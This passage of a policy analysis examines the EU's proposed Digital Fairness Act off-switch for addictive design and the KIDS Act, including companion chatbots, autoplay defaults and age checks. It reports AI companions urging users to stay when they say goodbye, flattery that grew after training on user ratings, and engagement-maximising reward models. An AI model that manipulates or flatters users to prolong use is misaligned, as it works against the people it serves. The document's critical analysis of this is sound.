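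Some users of ordinary companion chatbots describe benefits that average results would hide. Maples, Cerit, Vishwanath and Pea surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika for *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), and 3% credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no control group and included only current users, but it still gives lawmakers a reason to be careful about banning companion chatbots. Lawsuits by bereaved families who blame the chatbots for a death are a reason to be careful about allowing them. Trials of a few hundred volunteers are too small to show how often either outcome occurs.

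### Whether warmth alone is enough

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they have lost their job, and the assistant replies that this sounds very hard and asks whether they want to talk about it. If a warm reply that invites another message were enough to bring a chatbot under Article 17, the article would cover nearly every modern chatbot, and a company could comply only by offering a cold version.

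The two conditions in the rule should prevent this. Sympathy is part of ordinary courtesy, and a doctor or a bank clerk can show it without becoming a friend. A chatbot begins to simulate a relationship when it refers to its own feelings or needs, or to a shared past and future. For example, "That sounds hard" is a response to the user's situation, but "I was worried about you all night" implies a relationship that doesn't exist.

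This line would be fairly easy to apply, because an auditor can search conversations for such statements. But it would miss part of what makes people attached. Roeingh points out that consistently empathic, agreeable and human-like replies can feel relational even if the bot never calls itself a friend. The steering trials support that concern, since people became more attached to moderate versions than to intense ones, so a company could delete every "I missed you" and keep most of the effect.

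An authority cannot always judge a chatbot's messages one at a time. In Roeingh's example, a companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child that it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but repeated over months they may teach the child to rely on the chatbot instead of on people. The same can happen to adults. An authority could treat the pattern as one course of conduct if it had the conversation logs.

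Roeingh also asks when attachment becomes dependency, and locates the grey area in bots that act upset when the user leaves, present themselves as irreplaceable or draw the user away from other people. The KIDS Act needs that boundary because it targets emotional dependency. The DFA needs it less, since its test is whether the simulation encourages compulsive or excessive use. If someone is fond of a companion, talks to it for 20 minutes every evening and stops without difficulty, their attachment would not by itself bring the app within the article, but a feature that foreseeably kept other users up until three in the morning would.

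### What "off" means when the relationship is the product

Article 17 makes sense for companion apps only if the "off" setting removes some of the companion's behaviour and leaves a usable service. Users can already close or delete the app, so a switch that turned off the whole companion would add nothing. Eastmoney's account of the draft supports this reading, since it refers to switching off the relevant functions rather than the AI system.

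The techniques differ a good deal in how easily a company could separate them from the rest.

| Technique | What the app could do when the user switches it off |
|---|---|
| Appeals to stay | Accept a goodbye and end the conversation |
| Unprompted messages | Send nothing until the user writes |
| Memory of personal details | Ignore earlier conversations, without deleting them |
| Persistent persona | Answer as a plain assistant with no name or life story |
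| Expressions of affection | Stop claiming feelings about the user |
| Flattery | Assess the user's ideas and conduct as frankly as a stranger's |

The rows on appeals and messages are straightforward. Removing these functions would leave the companion's character unchanged, and the user would lose only the pressure to stay or return. Few people would install an app to have it argue when they say goodbye, so a company could hardly claim that these functions are the product.

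Several assistants already let users turn memory on or off, but if turning it off erased everything, some people would leave it on to avoid losing months of shared history. Turning it off would be easier to try if memory were only paused and could be restored. The company would also need an exception for information about a risk of suicide, as Roeingh's example shows.

Persona and affection are harder to make optional. Without them, a companion app becomes a general assistant, and probably a poor one. A company could argue that it has no duty to offer a product its customers didn't come for. The likely answer is that the rule covers only simulation that encourages continued interaction. On a narrow reading, the app could keep a loving character as long as users could stop it from using affection to keep them in the app. A broader reading would require every companion app to offer a neutral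 mode. The narrow reading better fits a rule meant to give adults control without abolishing services they like, but lawmakers should write it into the article because the reported wording supports the broader reading equally well.

A company can reduce flattery by instructing the model to be frank, training another version or adjusting its internal activity, as the steering trials did. None of these methods guarantees that the flattery will stop, and it has no separate component that a programmer could disconnect. Turning "off" a trained behaviour can therefore only mean reducing it by a measured amount, and someone has to decide how large the reduction must be. If manipulative farewells dropped from 37% to 1%, most people would call the switch effective, but at 15% the company would only have turned the behaviour down.

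The designers also have to prevent the companion from discouraging users from using the switch. If the character pleaded with a user not to "change" it, the chatbot would be using the same technique that the user wanted to turn off, and the company would probably breach Article 29.

### Proving that a trained behaviour prolongs use

A chatbot's manner comes from training on huge amounts of text and then from developers rewarding some replies more than others. This makes it harder to trace to a specific decision than autoplay, where an authority can point to a line of code and the date a manager approved it. Roeingh sees a potential gap in the KIDS Act because its article on chatbots does not expressly address model training, which produces the behaviour. A test based on foreseeable effects would largely close that gap in the DFA, because the authority would have to show what the system does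 and what effects follow, but not how the behaviour arose.

The authority could begin with an audit like the one by De Freitas and his colleagues. Investigators would run a few hundred scripted conversations, say goodbye in each and count how often the chatbot urges the user to stay. They would need many conversations because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, which makes a single alarming screenshot weak evidence. A company may object that simulated users are unlike real ones. It could rebut the audit with its own logs, which the authority should request anyway.

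An audit can show how often a behaviour occurs, but not that it keeps people talking. To show that, the authority would need a randomised comparison like the one for autoplay. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 users get the ordinary companion and another 10,000 get a version that doesn't urge them to stay when they say goodbye. If the first group stays an average of six minutes after saying goodbye and the second stays one, the appeals to stay account for the extra five minutes. This difference would not prove that users' judgment was impaired, but the finding that people stay out of curiosity or annoyance would help show that it was.

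Companies often have such comparisons already. Irvine, Boubert, Raina and colleagues (2023) describe one in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, about the companion app Chai. They trained a second model to predict from users' behaviour which replies would keep a conversation going. The chatbot drafted several replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who returned by more than 30%. A single document like this would establish purpose, cause and effect for an authority, but companies rarely publish one.

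A case is harder when engagement was a side effect. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Small-scale tests suggested that users liked the new version, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI did not set out to create dependence, but since then developers cannot easily claim that flattery is an unforeseeable result of training on user approval.

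Responsibility is less clear when users write the characters. Character.AI hosts many personas created by the public, and a user may have instructed one to be jealous. Under a foreseeability test, the company should still be responsible even if it did not design the jealousy, because it chooses the model, runs the service, earns money from the conversations and could apply a user's switch to every character on the platform.

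### Disabling a companion that someone is attached to

Companies have changed AI companions without asking users, so the effects on attached users are fairly well documented. In February 2023 Replika's developer removed erotic role play from the app, then restored it for existing customers the following month. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by De Freitas, Castelo, Uğuralp and Oğuz-Uğuralp, draws on users' posts and experiments. Many users felt that the company had replaced their companion with someone else, and they mourned the old one. In a further survey, users said they felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

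Shutdowns had similar effects on some people. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) collected accounts from 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023. Some grieved as they would for a person, others took the closure calmly, and some tried to rebuild their companion on another service. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Users who missed the old model's warmth protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

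In all these cases, the company made the decision. Users who turn off affection because they want to sleep more should be less distressed, since they chose the change and can reverse it, but no trial has tested this. The most dependent users might never use the setting, or might turn affection back on the same night. A setting that reduces affection gradually, first by stopping unprompted messages, might suit them better than an abrupt change.

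The Replika episode is more relevant to a stricter law. If Parliament required relationship-simulating AI to be off by default and applied the rule to existing accounts, many attached users could open the app and find that their companion no longer acted like the one they knew. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the default to new accounts or by making companies ask existing users before the change. They would also have to prevent companies from having the companion itself ask for permission.

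### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States

American states have so far relied more on warnings and crisis procedures than on user controls. New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, requires companion operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued interaction. California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires a similar crisis procedure, a disclosure whenever a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and extra protection for users the operator knows are minors. It excludes bots used only for customer service. In August, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) treated both laws, together with Connecticut's SB 5, as constraints on companion platforms, and noted that Californians can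 sue without waiting for a regulator. The DFA's switch would go further than the New York and California laws by giving adults a right to disable the behaviour that keeps them talking. An early version of the Californian bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage excessive engagement, but legislators removed that part. The American laws are stronger on emergencies, because a reminder or crisis procedure reaches users who have never opened the settings, whereas Article 17 helps only those who know they want to disable the behaviour.

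## An off switch or off by default

Under Article 17, people who watch longer than they mean to would have to find a control and turn autoplay off. Many critics prefer a rule that makes autoplay off by default, so that people who like it would have to turn it on. Users could choose either setting under both rules, so the dispute is mostly about people who never open the settings.

### What the control has to do

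Any trader that targets EU consumers and uses a covered feature would have to offer the control. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) lists endless scrolling, autoplay, daily streaks and misleading push notifications among the features that users could turn off. This list is the best evidence so far that the published article covers notifications. The word "misleading" is puzzling because a notification that deceives people is usually unlawful anyway. It may refer to messages that look more urgent or personal than they are. Games would also need a switch for paid loot boxes, since Stanciuc reports that every player, adult or not, could disable them.

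Virkkunen told journalists that the option must be "very visible", according to Ströbele Romero. A button next to the video player would clearly meet that standard, but an entry on the fourth page of a settings menu would not. Most apps would probably choose something in between, such as a line near the top of the settings, and authorities would have to decide whether that was enough.

It is unclear from published accounts of the article whether a company must offer one switch for everything or one for each feature. Separate switches would let a language learner keep the streak but stop the notifications, while a single switch would help someone who wants to turn everything off and doesn't know what the features are called. Lawmakers could require both at little extra cost.

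They also leave open how long the choice lasts. On any sensible reading it has to persist, because a viewer who turns autoplay off at night and finds it on again in the morning has only paused it. A Dutch case shows why lawmakers should write this into the article. Facebook and Instagram offered the unprofiled feed that the DSA requires, but both apps went back to the profiled one when the user closed them. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice last for Dutch users. Meta said it would appeal. A sentence in Article 17 stating that the choice applies on all the user's devices until the user changes it would spare consumers a similar lawsuit.

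### Why the Commission rejected off by default

The Commission considered the stricter rule, disabling addictive features by default, for well over a year. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, who heads the Commission's consumer law unit, said in early 2025 that letting users turn the features off was "a real possibility", and the Commission was then also considering disabling them by default. MLex listed the off-by-default option among the measures that an outside study for the Commission would explore.

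The impact assessment then examined a requirement to disable attention-maximising features by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected it partly out of concern about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

The concern about consumers' experience is reasonable if most people like a feature, since they would all have to turn it back on. The concern about business models is harder to assess. A video service might lose revenue because people stop watching when they had planned to, which is the rule's purpose, or because people who enjoy autoplay never discover how to turn it on, which benefits nobody. A forecast of total revenue cannot separate these losses. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a report published before the proposal by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, also urged lawmakers to balance consumer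 protection against competitiveness.

Critics point out that the Commission rejected the option favoured in its own consultation. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted consumers to opt in to such features. That figure excludes respondents who did not support EU action. If the supporters were the same people as the 70% of respondents who wanted binding rules on addictive design, the 58% would amount to about 41% of all respondents.

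### The case for each rule

Virkkunen conceded that addictive design can harm adults too, but said that many adults like these features, such as streaks for exercising or learning a language. The 2020 experiment on phone use supports her, since many participants were content with how much they used their phones. An off switch lets them keep the features and lets others turn them off, without officials having to decide how much video is too much for an adult. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on the safety of online platforms, similarly argues for tools that help people set their own boundaries. But it goes further than Article 17, because its "gold standard" is a time limit that users impose on themselves and cannot skip.

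EDRi points to the imbalance between a company that tests its design on millions of people and a single user with a settings menu. It argues that individual vigilance cannot counter manipulation built into a system, so the trader should be responsible. Under its proposal, features that encourage people to spend time or money would be off in the basic version of a service. Users could turn them on by an explicit choice and off again with one clearly visible control. Katarina Barley, a Social Democratic member of Parliament, also objects to shifting responsibility onto users. Applying the same rule to all users would also give services less need to check anyone's age.

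Some critics want bans. EDRi proposes a blacklist of tactics that always undermine autonomy and a "grey list" of high-risk features that companies could use only with a strong justification. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) also calls for blacklisting some addictive practices. The best argument for a ban is that it works even if users never change a setting and the company opposes it. But the evidence on streaks and endless feeds is too weak to justify taking them away from people who like them. Freshfields, a law firm, warned before the proposal appeared that design rules could ban functions that users value and that help platforms stand out from competitors. This is a good objection to bans, but it has little force against a switch because every function would remain available.

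Others oppose requiring even an off switch. ITIF predicts that intervening in platform design will create uncertainty and lead to arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement, and it accuses officials of "cosplaying product managers". CIPL (2025), a think tank within the law firm Hunton that is partly funded by more than 85 member companies, asked the Commission to update its guidance first and to legislate only as a last resort, through narrow amendments to existing laws. Opponents can also point out that Netflix and YouTube let viewers turn off autoplay before any law required it. Companies have some reason to provide such a setting if customers value it.

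That argument is stronger for subscription services than for those funded by advertising. A subscriber who watches less still pays the same fee, but a social network loses advertising revenue when its users spend less time on it. A company can also remove a voluntary setting whenever it wants. ITIF's concern about uncertainty is more serious, but it is about how the features are defined. Once a company knows that its autoplay is covered, adding a switch is a small and fairly predictable task.

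Van Sparrentak, the Greens' negotiator, noted that technology companies had asked for the opt-out model. Their preference suggests that they expect few people to use the switch, though it doesn't prove that the model is bad for consumers.

### Why people keep the settings they are given

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) combined 58 studies that compared different defaults. On average, making an option the default had an effect large enough to raise its uptake from 50% to roughly 75%, though the results varied widely. One reason is that keeping a default takes no effort. People may also read the default as a recommendation, or treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. The effect was larger when the default worked in either of these last two ways.

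The best-known everyday example is about pensions. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its savings plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up to join.

Viewers would probably be less likely to keep autoplay off by default than people were to keep the pension default. A pension setting is easy to forget for years, but viewers who miss autoplay would be reminded that they could turn it on every time a video ended, several times an evening. When autoplay is on, viewers who would rather be without it get fewer reminders that they can turn it off, because the next video has already started.

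Companies can also work against a default they dislike. In 2010 American banks had to start getting customers' consent before charging them overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and everyday card payments. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) describes how banks campaigned for that consent, and how customers who overdrew often were especially likely to give it. Video services would have the same motive to persuade users to turn autoplay back on. If the heaviest viewers were the first to agree, an off-by-default rule would help them least.

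### Apple's tracking question

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. The analytics company Flurry found that about 12% of users worldwide allowed tracking in the first weeks and about 25% a year later. AppsFlyer, another analytics company, counted only people who had seen the request and found that nearly half allowed tracking.

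Before 2021, tracking on the iPhone was on by default, and users could limit it in the settings. Industry estimates suggest that between a fifth and a third of them had done so. After Apple required apps to ask permission, at least half refused. The firms counted in different ways, so the direction of the change is clear but its size is only approximate.

The result is a poor guide to autoplay for two reasons. Users see almost no benefit from tracking, while autoplay saves them from reaching for the remote control, so more people would presumably agree to it. Apple also controls the form of the question, lets each app ask it only once and earns nothing from the app's advertising when people agree. Under the DFA, a video service would write its own question, and people would answer "Keep the fun going?" differently from "Start the next video automatically?"

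Only the way Apple asks carries over from its case. Apple's rule forces people to answer, so it differs both from a switch that few people find and from a default that many never change. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) tested all three approaches in an online experiment about organ donation with 161 people. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors. When they were donors by default, 82% stayed donors, and when they had to choose, 79% said yes. The opt-in rule hid what most people wanted. The same could happen with a popular feature that is off by default, or with an unpopular one that is on.

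### Unprofiled feeds and screen-time tools

The unprofiled feeds that the DSA requires have produced little usable evidence for Article 17, although they should be its closest precedent. The requirement is European, applies to the same companies and lets users switch off profiled recommendations, which many people criticise. But the DSA doesn't oblige platforms to publish how many people choose the unprofiled feed, and uptake would be a poor measure of what users want on an app that keeps undoing their choice. Uptake could also be low because the alternative is bad, as the chronological feeds in the 2020 experiment with Meta may have been. Turning off autoplay doesn't change the quality of the videos, so users have less reason to regret it.

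Parliament and the Council could avoid repeating this mistake by making companies report how many users turn each feature off and how many later turn it back on.

Many Android phones already had a tool for setting screen-time limits before the 2020 phone experiment, but nearly all participants set limits once a survey guided them through it. A switch that an app presents during sign-up could therefore have a much larger effect than the same switch in a menu.

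People who do choose a restriction often benefit from it. *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen, 2023) followed 280 people who had installed an app that makes them wait briefly before opening a distracting one. In 36% of cases, they then decided not to open it. These people had sought help, so the result is weak evidence about users who have not.

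A default can also fail. Internal TikTok documents that became public in a Kentucky lawsuit showed that a 60-minute limit, on by default for teenagers, had cut their average use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The voluntary limits in the 2020 experiment had a much larger effect. The groups and tools were different, but the comparison suggests that a remedy should not be judged by its default alone. Users who reached TikTok's limit could enter a passcode and carry on, whereas autoplay that is off by default stays off until someone changes it.

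### How many people would go without autoplay

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of default matters. Suppose a video service has one million users, of whom 300,000 would rather not have autoplay and 700,000 would like it. Only 20% of users who are unhappy with a setting ever change it. Suppose also that if the service had to ask everyone once, with no answer preselected, 10% of each group would answer against their preference by mistake or in haste.

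| Rule | Users without autoplay | Have it but would rather not | Lack it but would like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default, with an off switch | 60,000 | 240,000 | 0 |
| Off by default, and the service never asks | 860,000 | 0 | 560,000 |
| The service asks everyone once | 340,000 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

In this example, the off switch helps only a fifth of the people it is meant for. Turning autoplay off by default helps all of them, but leaves more people with the wrong setting overall because most users like autoplay. Asking users to choose leaves the fewest people with the wrong setting.

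Counting people is not enough, however, since having unwanted autoplay may be worse than lacking autoplay one would like. Let *w* be the share of users who would rather be without it, and *s* the share of dissatisfied users who change the setting. An off switch leaves *w*(1 − *s*) of all users with unwanted autoplay, and off by default leaves (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*) without autoplay they would enjoy. If the average harm is *A* for someone in the first situation and *B* for someone in the second, off by default does less harm when

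*w* × *A* > (1 − *w*) × *B*.

The factor (1 − *s*) cancels out, so people's inertia doesn't affect which default is better, provided that both groups are equally slow to act. Inertia does make the choice of default more important. With *w* at 30%, off by default is better if unwanted autoplay does more than 2.3 times as much harm as missing autoplay.

Turning autoplay off by default may well be the better rule, given how much viewing autoplay added in the Netflix experiment. Someone who misses it only has to press a button between episodes. Viewers who miss it will also probably change the setting sooner than viewers who would rather watch less, because they notice at once that it's off and the company will gladly help them turn it on. Streaks may be better left on by default. A learner who never finds the streak counter could lose a habit they wanted, and few studies suggest that streaks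 make people spend much more time than they want to.

A single default for every feature in Article 17 is therefore hard to justify. Lawmakers could set a default for each feature, or require services to ask users once, in a neutral question, about the features with the weakest evidence. The question would need fixed wording, as on the iPhone, or companies will write it to get a yes.

### Whether the switch would become another cookie banner

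Van Sparrentak told Parliament's consumer protection committee that the rule would turn into another "silly cookie banner". As Ströbele Romero explains the remark, people would have to accept or reject a list of addictive features whenever they opened a site or an app. Domínguez de Olazábal fears that inconvenient switches could lead to calls to weaken the DFA in the name of simplification. With cookie consent, companies made the process hard to navigate, and others then used the public's irritation to argue against privacy law.

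The comparison with cookie banners is partly backwards. EU law makes most tracking cookies off by default, so websites interrupt every visitor to ask for consent. Article 17 would let autoplay run without anyone's agreement, and a company that profits from autoplay has good reason not to mention that users can turn it off. The more likely failure is that users forget the switch exists. Banners are a greater risk under the off-by-default rule that the critics prefer, because it would give services a reason to keep asking users to turn autoplay on.

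The obstacles that Domínguez de Olazábal describes could arise under either rule. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met a minimal set of legal requirements. In a small experiment, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. A company could easily design an off switch to discourage its use, by making "on" a large coloured button and "off" a grey link.

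Article 29, which Sibony and colleagues class as an outright ban on circumvention, addresses that kind of design. It should cover a switch that resets itself, a warning that the app "may not work properly" without autoplay, or a feature renamed so that the company can ignore the user's earlier choice.

But the design tricks that spread through cookie banners were mostly unlawful too. They survived because authorities acted slowly against a very large number of websites, and Article 29 would also work only as well as it is enforced. Its effect also depends on what Article 17 requires. If that is only a switch somewhere in the settings, a company could put one there, label it honestly and never mention it again without undermining the requirement, even if only 1% of its users find it.

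Article 29 also doesn't reduce the number of choices people have to make. Someone with 15 apps would have to find 15 switches. This is less tiresome than cookie banners, since most people use a few apps heavily and can store a choice in their account, but it still favours people with time and patience. A setting on the phone would solve the problem, because the user would turn off autoplay or streaks once and every app would have to obey the signal. EDRi wants services to honour such machine-readable signals for consent to data processing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed something similar for cookies, along with one-click refusal and a six-month wait before a site may ask again. Parliament and the Council could add the same three requirements to Article 17 whichever default they choose.

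## Stricter rules for children

Under the DFA, children would have the same off switch as adults, because Article 17 covers consumers of every age. The KIDS Act would require services to remove addictive features from minors' accounts, whether or not the minors use a switch. It would also require most social media to refuse younger children their own accounts.

The two proposals also cover different businesses. The DFA applies to any trader with EU consumers. According to Galissaire, the design rules in the KIDS Act apply to social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, AI companions, general chatbots and app stores. They cover a language-learning app only if it also works as a game or a social network. Otherwise, the app's streak feature would stay on for a 14-year-old until she turned it off, as it would for an adult.

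### How the KIDS Act came about

In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). National governments were already choosing their own limits. The Next Web (2026) reported that by May France had approved a bill banning under-15s from social media, Spain planned a limit of 16, and Austria, Denmark and Slovenia were drafting rules at 14 or 15. One aim of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is to replace these differing rules with a single age.

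An expert panel backed by von der Leyen issued its report on 13 July 2026. The 156-page report recommended EU-wide restrictions for under-13s and safer design (Schaefer, 2026, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). The panel also favoured letting member states add limits for older teenagers (European Audiovisual Observatory, *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*). Von der Leyen spoke of "phased and gradual access" by age (Fortune, 2026).

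A day later, EU lawmakers demanded a "youth mode" in which platforms would turn off addictive features and targeted advertising for children. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) names only Parliament's culture committee, which does not speak for the whole Parliament or the Commission, so the headline's "EU" is too broad.

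Reuters obtained a draft of the KIDS Act three days before the Commission published the text on 17 September. According to TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids*, which relied on Reuters, the draft would have restricted under-15s' access to chatbots and online games as well as to social media and video platforms, with exceptions for supervised use. In the published text, the age limits apply only to accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Games and chatbots must follow design rules, but a 14-year-old may use them. Parliament might try to restore an age limit for AI companions, since it asked for one in 2025.

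The KIDS Act is still a proposal, and the European Commission has been collecting comments on it (*Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*).

### Ages and features

News coverage concentrated on the age limit of 15. According to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, that limit is only a small part of the proposal, which has more than 40 articles, mostly about design and age checks.

The limit applies to services that pose a risk to children under 15. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, explains that any one of five characteristics is enough:

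- live broadcasting to an open audience;
- contact with people the user does not already know;
- recommendations based on profiling;
- recommendations of people or content from outside the user's connections;
- features that allow uninterrupted viewing, reward interaction or prompt users to come back.

Nearly every large platform has at least one of these. A network that let pupils write only to classmates and sent no suggestions or reminders might have none, and could then accept younger children.

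| Age | Access to the social networks and video platforms covered |
|---|---|
| Under 3 | None |
| 3 to 12 | Video services made for children, through a guardian's account, for up to an hour a day and without recommendations |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a guardian sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | An account of their own, without parental permission but with the design rules for minors |

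Press reports differ on how mini accounts would be restricted. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that they would be limited to child-friendly video services, but Rijo, who goes through the proposal article by article, reports that this limit would apply only to younger children.

Article 9 would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire's examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly. Adults would be able to switch most of these features on or off under the DFA.

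Article 10 would require platforms to base minors' recommendations mainly on what the minors say they want to see. Recommendations based on "implicit" signals, such as how long someone watched a clip, would be off by default. If a girl lingered on dieting videos without asking for more, the platform could not, by default, use her viewing time to recommend others. It would also have to consider the risk of repeatedly showing her the same kind of video, even if each one is harmless.

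Other protections for under-18s include private profiles and a ban on night-time notifications and messages from strangers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). AI companions would be off by default for minors. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Virkkunen said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, which should reduce emotional dependence. A pupil could still ask an AI assistant to explain fractions.

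These accounts don't specify who may turn a companion on. The default will stop few of the children who want a companion if they can turn it on themselves with one tap. If only a parent can do it, the rule comes close to an age limit of 18 for children whose parents refuse.

### How services would establish age

The design rules would protect every user unless the service has established that the user is over 18. Services would establish this through age assurance, which means either verifying a user's age, for example with an identity document, or estimating it, for example from a photograph of the user's face. The Act specifies when a service must verify and when an estimate is enough.

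The Commission has developed an open-source EU app for verifying age, which LaCasse expected by the end of 2026. Users prove their age to the app once, and it then confirms to websites that they are old enough without sharing their name or date of birth.

Platforms would also have to check the ages of existing account holders within six months of the rules taking effect, and disable the accounts of anyone who is under 15 or whose age they cannot establish. They would have to use an EU age verification solution unless they can already tell with high confidence that the holder is old enough. For example, someone who opened an account 15 years ago should not have to prove their age, but someone who joined recently may have to.

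The rules would also affect adults. If a 40-year-old shows that she is over 15 but not that she is over 18, the platform would have to give her the version for minors, without autoplay or an endless feed. In the DFA, the Commission rejected turning such features off by default for all adults, but the KIDS Act would do this for unverified adults on the platforms it covers. The lawyer Peter Caddock warns in Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026) that companies whose services are not aimed at children could face new obligations. How many adults notice a change will depend largely on whether platforms are allowed to estimate age in the background.

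### The DFA's own rules for minors

The DFA concentrates on how traders make money from minors, as in its ban on selling them loot boxes. Stanciuc adds in her article on the DFA that games could not offer minors "pay-to-win" or "pay-to-progress" mechanics, which sell an advantage over other players or faster progress. In-game currencies would be disabled for minors unless a parent approved them.

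The DFA would also ban profiled advertising aimed at minors and personalised prices that could harm them. Both bans apply only if the trader knows with "reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, which requires more than suspicion but less than proof. A trader has this knowledge if a player of its game has entered a birth date that makes him 14, or if its advertising system has placed a user in the "13 to 17" group. An online shop that has only a guest customer's delivery address does not, even if it sells mostly to teenagers.

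The threshold is reasonable, because a shop that had to be sure of every customer's age would ask all of them for identification. But it also gives traders an incentive not to find out how old their customers are. The DFA relies on the KIDS Act for age checks. If that Act failed, a game could ask players to tick a box saying they are adults, and an authority would have to show that the company knew otherwise, which would also make the ban on loot boxes for minors harder to enforce.

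Some of the gap would remain even if both proposals became law. The KIDS Act's list of services does not include ordinary online shops. The Act also treats users of unknown age as minors, while the DFA's rules on advertising and prices treat them as adults. A 16-year-old whose age has not been verified could therefore have autoplay removed but still see advertising based on profiling. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring a trader that treats someone as a minor under one act to do so under the other.

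### The case for treating children differently

The best-supported premise is that young people find it harder than adults do to stop using these products. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg and his colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and reported in 2018 that self-regulation kept improving until the mid-twenties. A design that makes it hard for adults to stop should, on average, have a stronger effect on 13-year-olds.

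Supporters of stricter rules argue that an off switch suits adults because they are entitled to decide how to spend their time, even if they choose badly. The law gives children less freedom, and they cannot, for example, gamble or take out a loan. Virkkunen's point that many adults like these features therefore carries less weight when the user is 13. Few people dispute that young children's choices should be limited in this way, but the case for limiting them weakens as children approach 18.

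It is much less certain that the features harm children more than they harm adults. The 2020 phone experiment had no participants under 18, and the law firm Slaughter and May calls the evidence on benefits and harms "intensely unresolved". Supporters can reply that lawmakers need not wait for better evidence, because a year of poor sleep at 14 may affect schooling in ways that are hard to repair. That is a reason for precaution, but it justifies a restriction only if children lose little from it.

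The design rules take little away from teenagers, who can still watch every video and write to every friend without autoplay. An account limit takes away much more, so the same premises support it less well. The Act's supporters also need to show that a redesigned platform would still be too dangerous for a 14-year-old with an ordinary account.

#### Everyone's privacy

A service that treats minors differently must also learn something about the age of its adult users. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schmon (2026) says in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* that the Act would put services behind age gates and undermine all users' privacy. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe told Reuters that the data from age checks would be an "attractive target for cybercriminals", as LaCasse reports. BEUC's director, Agustín Reyna,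 agreed that children need better protection but said that age verification was no "silver bullet".

An app that confirms only that someone is over 18 addresses part of this objection. It does not help with mini accounts, because a platform also needs some evidence that the adult is the child's guardian. CCIA mentioned data linking children with their parents, which seems the more serious risk.

#### Compulsion after 18

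Steinberg's results support protecting teenagers, but they also count against a sharp boundary at 18. Adults in the 2020 experiment also used their phones more than they wanted to. California's new ban on addictive features, which TechSpot mentions, stops at 16 rather than 18.

Every age limit is somewhat arbitrary, and adults' difficulty in stopping is no reason to protect children less. The objection applies better to the eighteenth birthday, when a platform could switch on autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks overnight for someone who has never had to resist them. Lawmakers could require platforms to keep these features off until the new adult turns them on, which would not affect older users.

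#### Being cut off from useful services

According to Inside Privacy, the French Constitutional Council struck down a law barring under-15s from social media because it restricted freedom of expression disproportionately. The Council also found that the law lacked adequate privacy safeguards for the age checks. The decision does not bind the EU, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedoms, and the KIDS Act could face a similar challenge.

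The Commission's proposal is milder than the French law because it lets 13- and 14-year-olds use social media with a guardian's help. This does little to help teenagers whose parents refuse, or who want support with a problem at home without a parent approving each contact.

Age limits are also easy to evade. In August, Australia's eSafety Commissioner found that teenagers were getting around the country's ban with relatively little trouble, LaCasse reports. Under the KIDS Act, a 14-year-old who passed as 16 would escape the one-hour cap, but she would have to pass as 18 to get a feed with autoplay. The design rules would therefore protect many children who evaded the account limit, which is another reason to regard these rules as the more valuable part of the Act.

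### A 14-year-old and a 19-year-old

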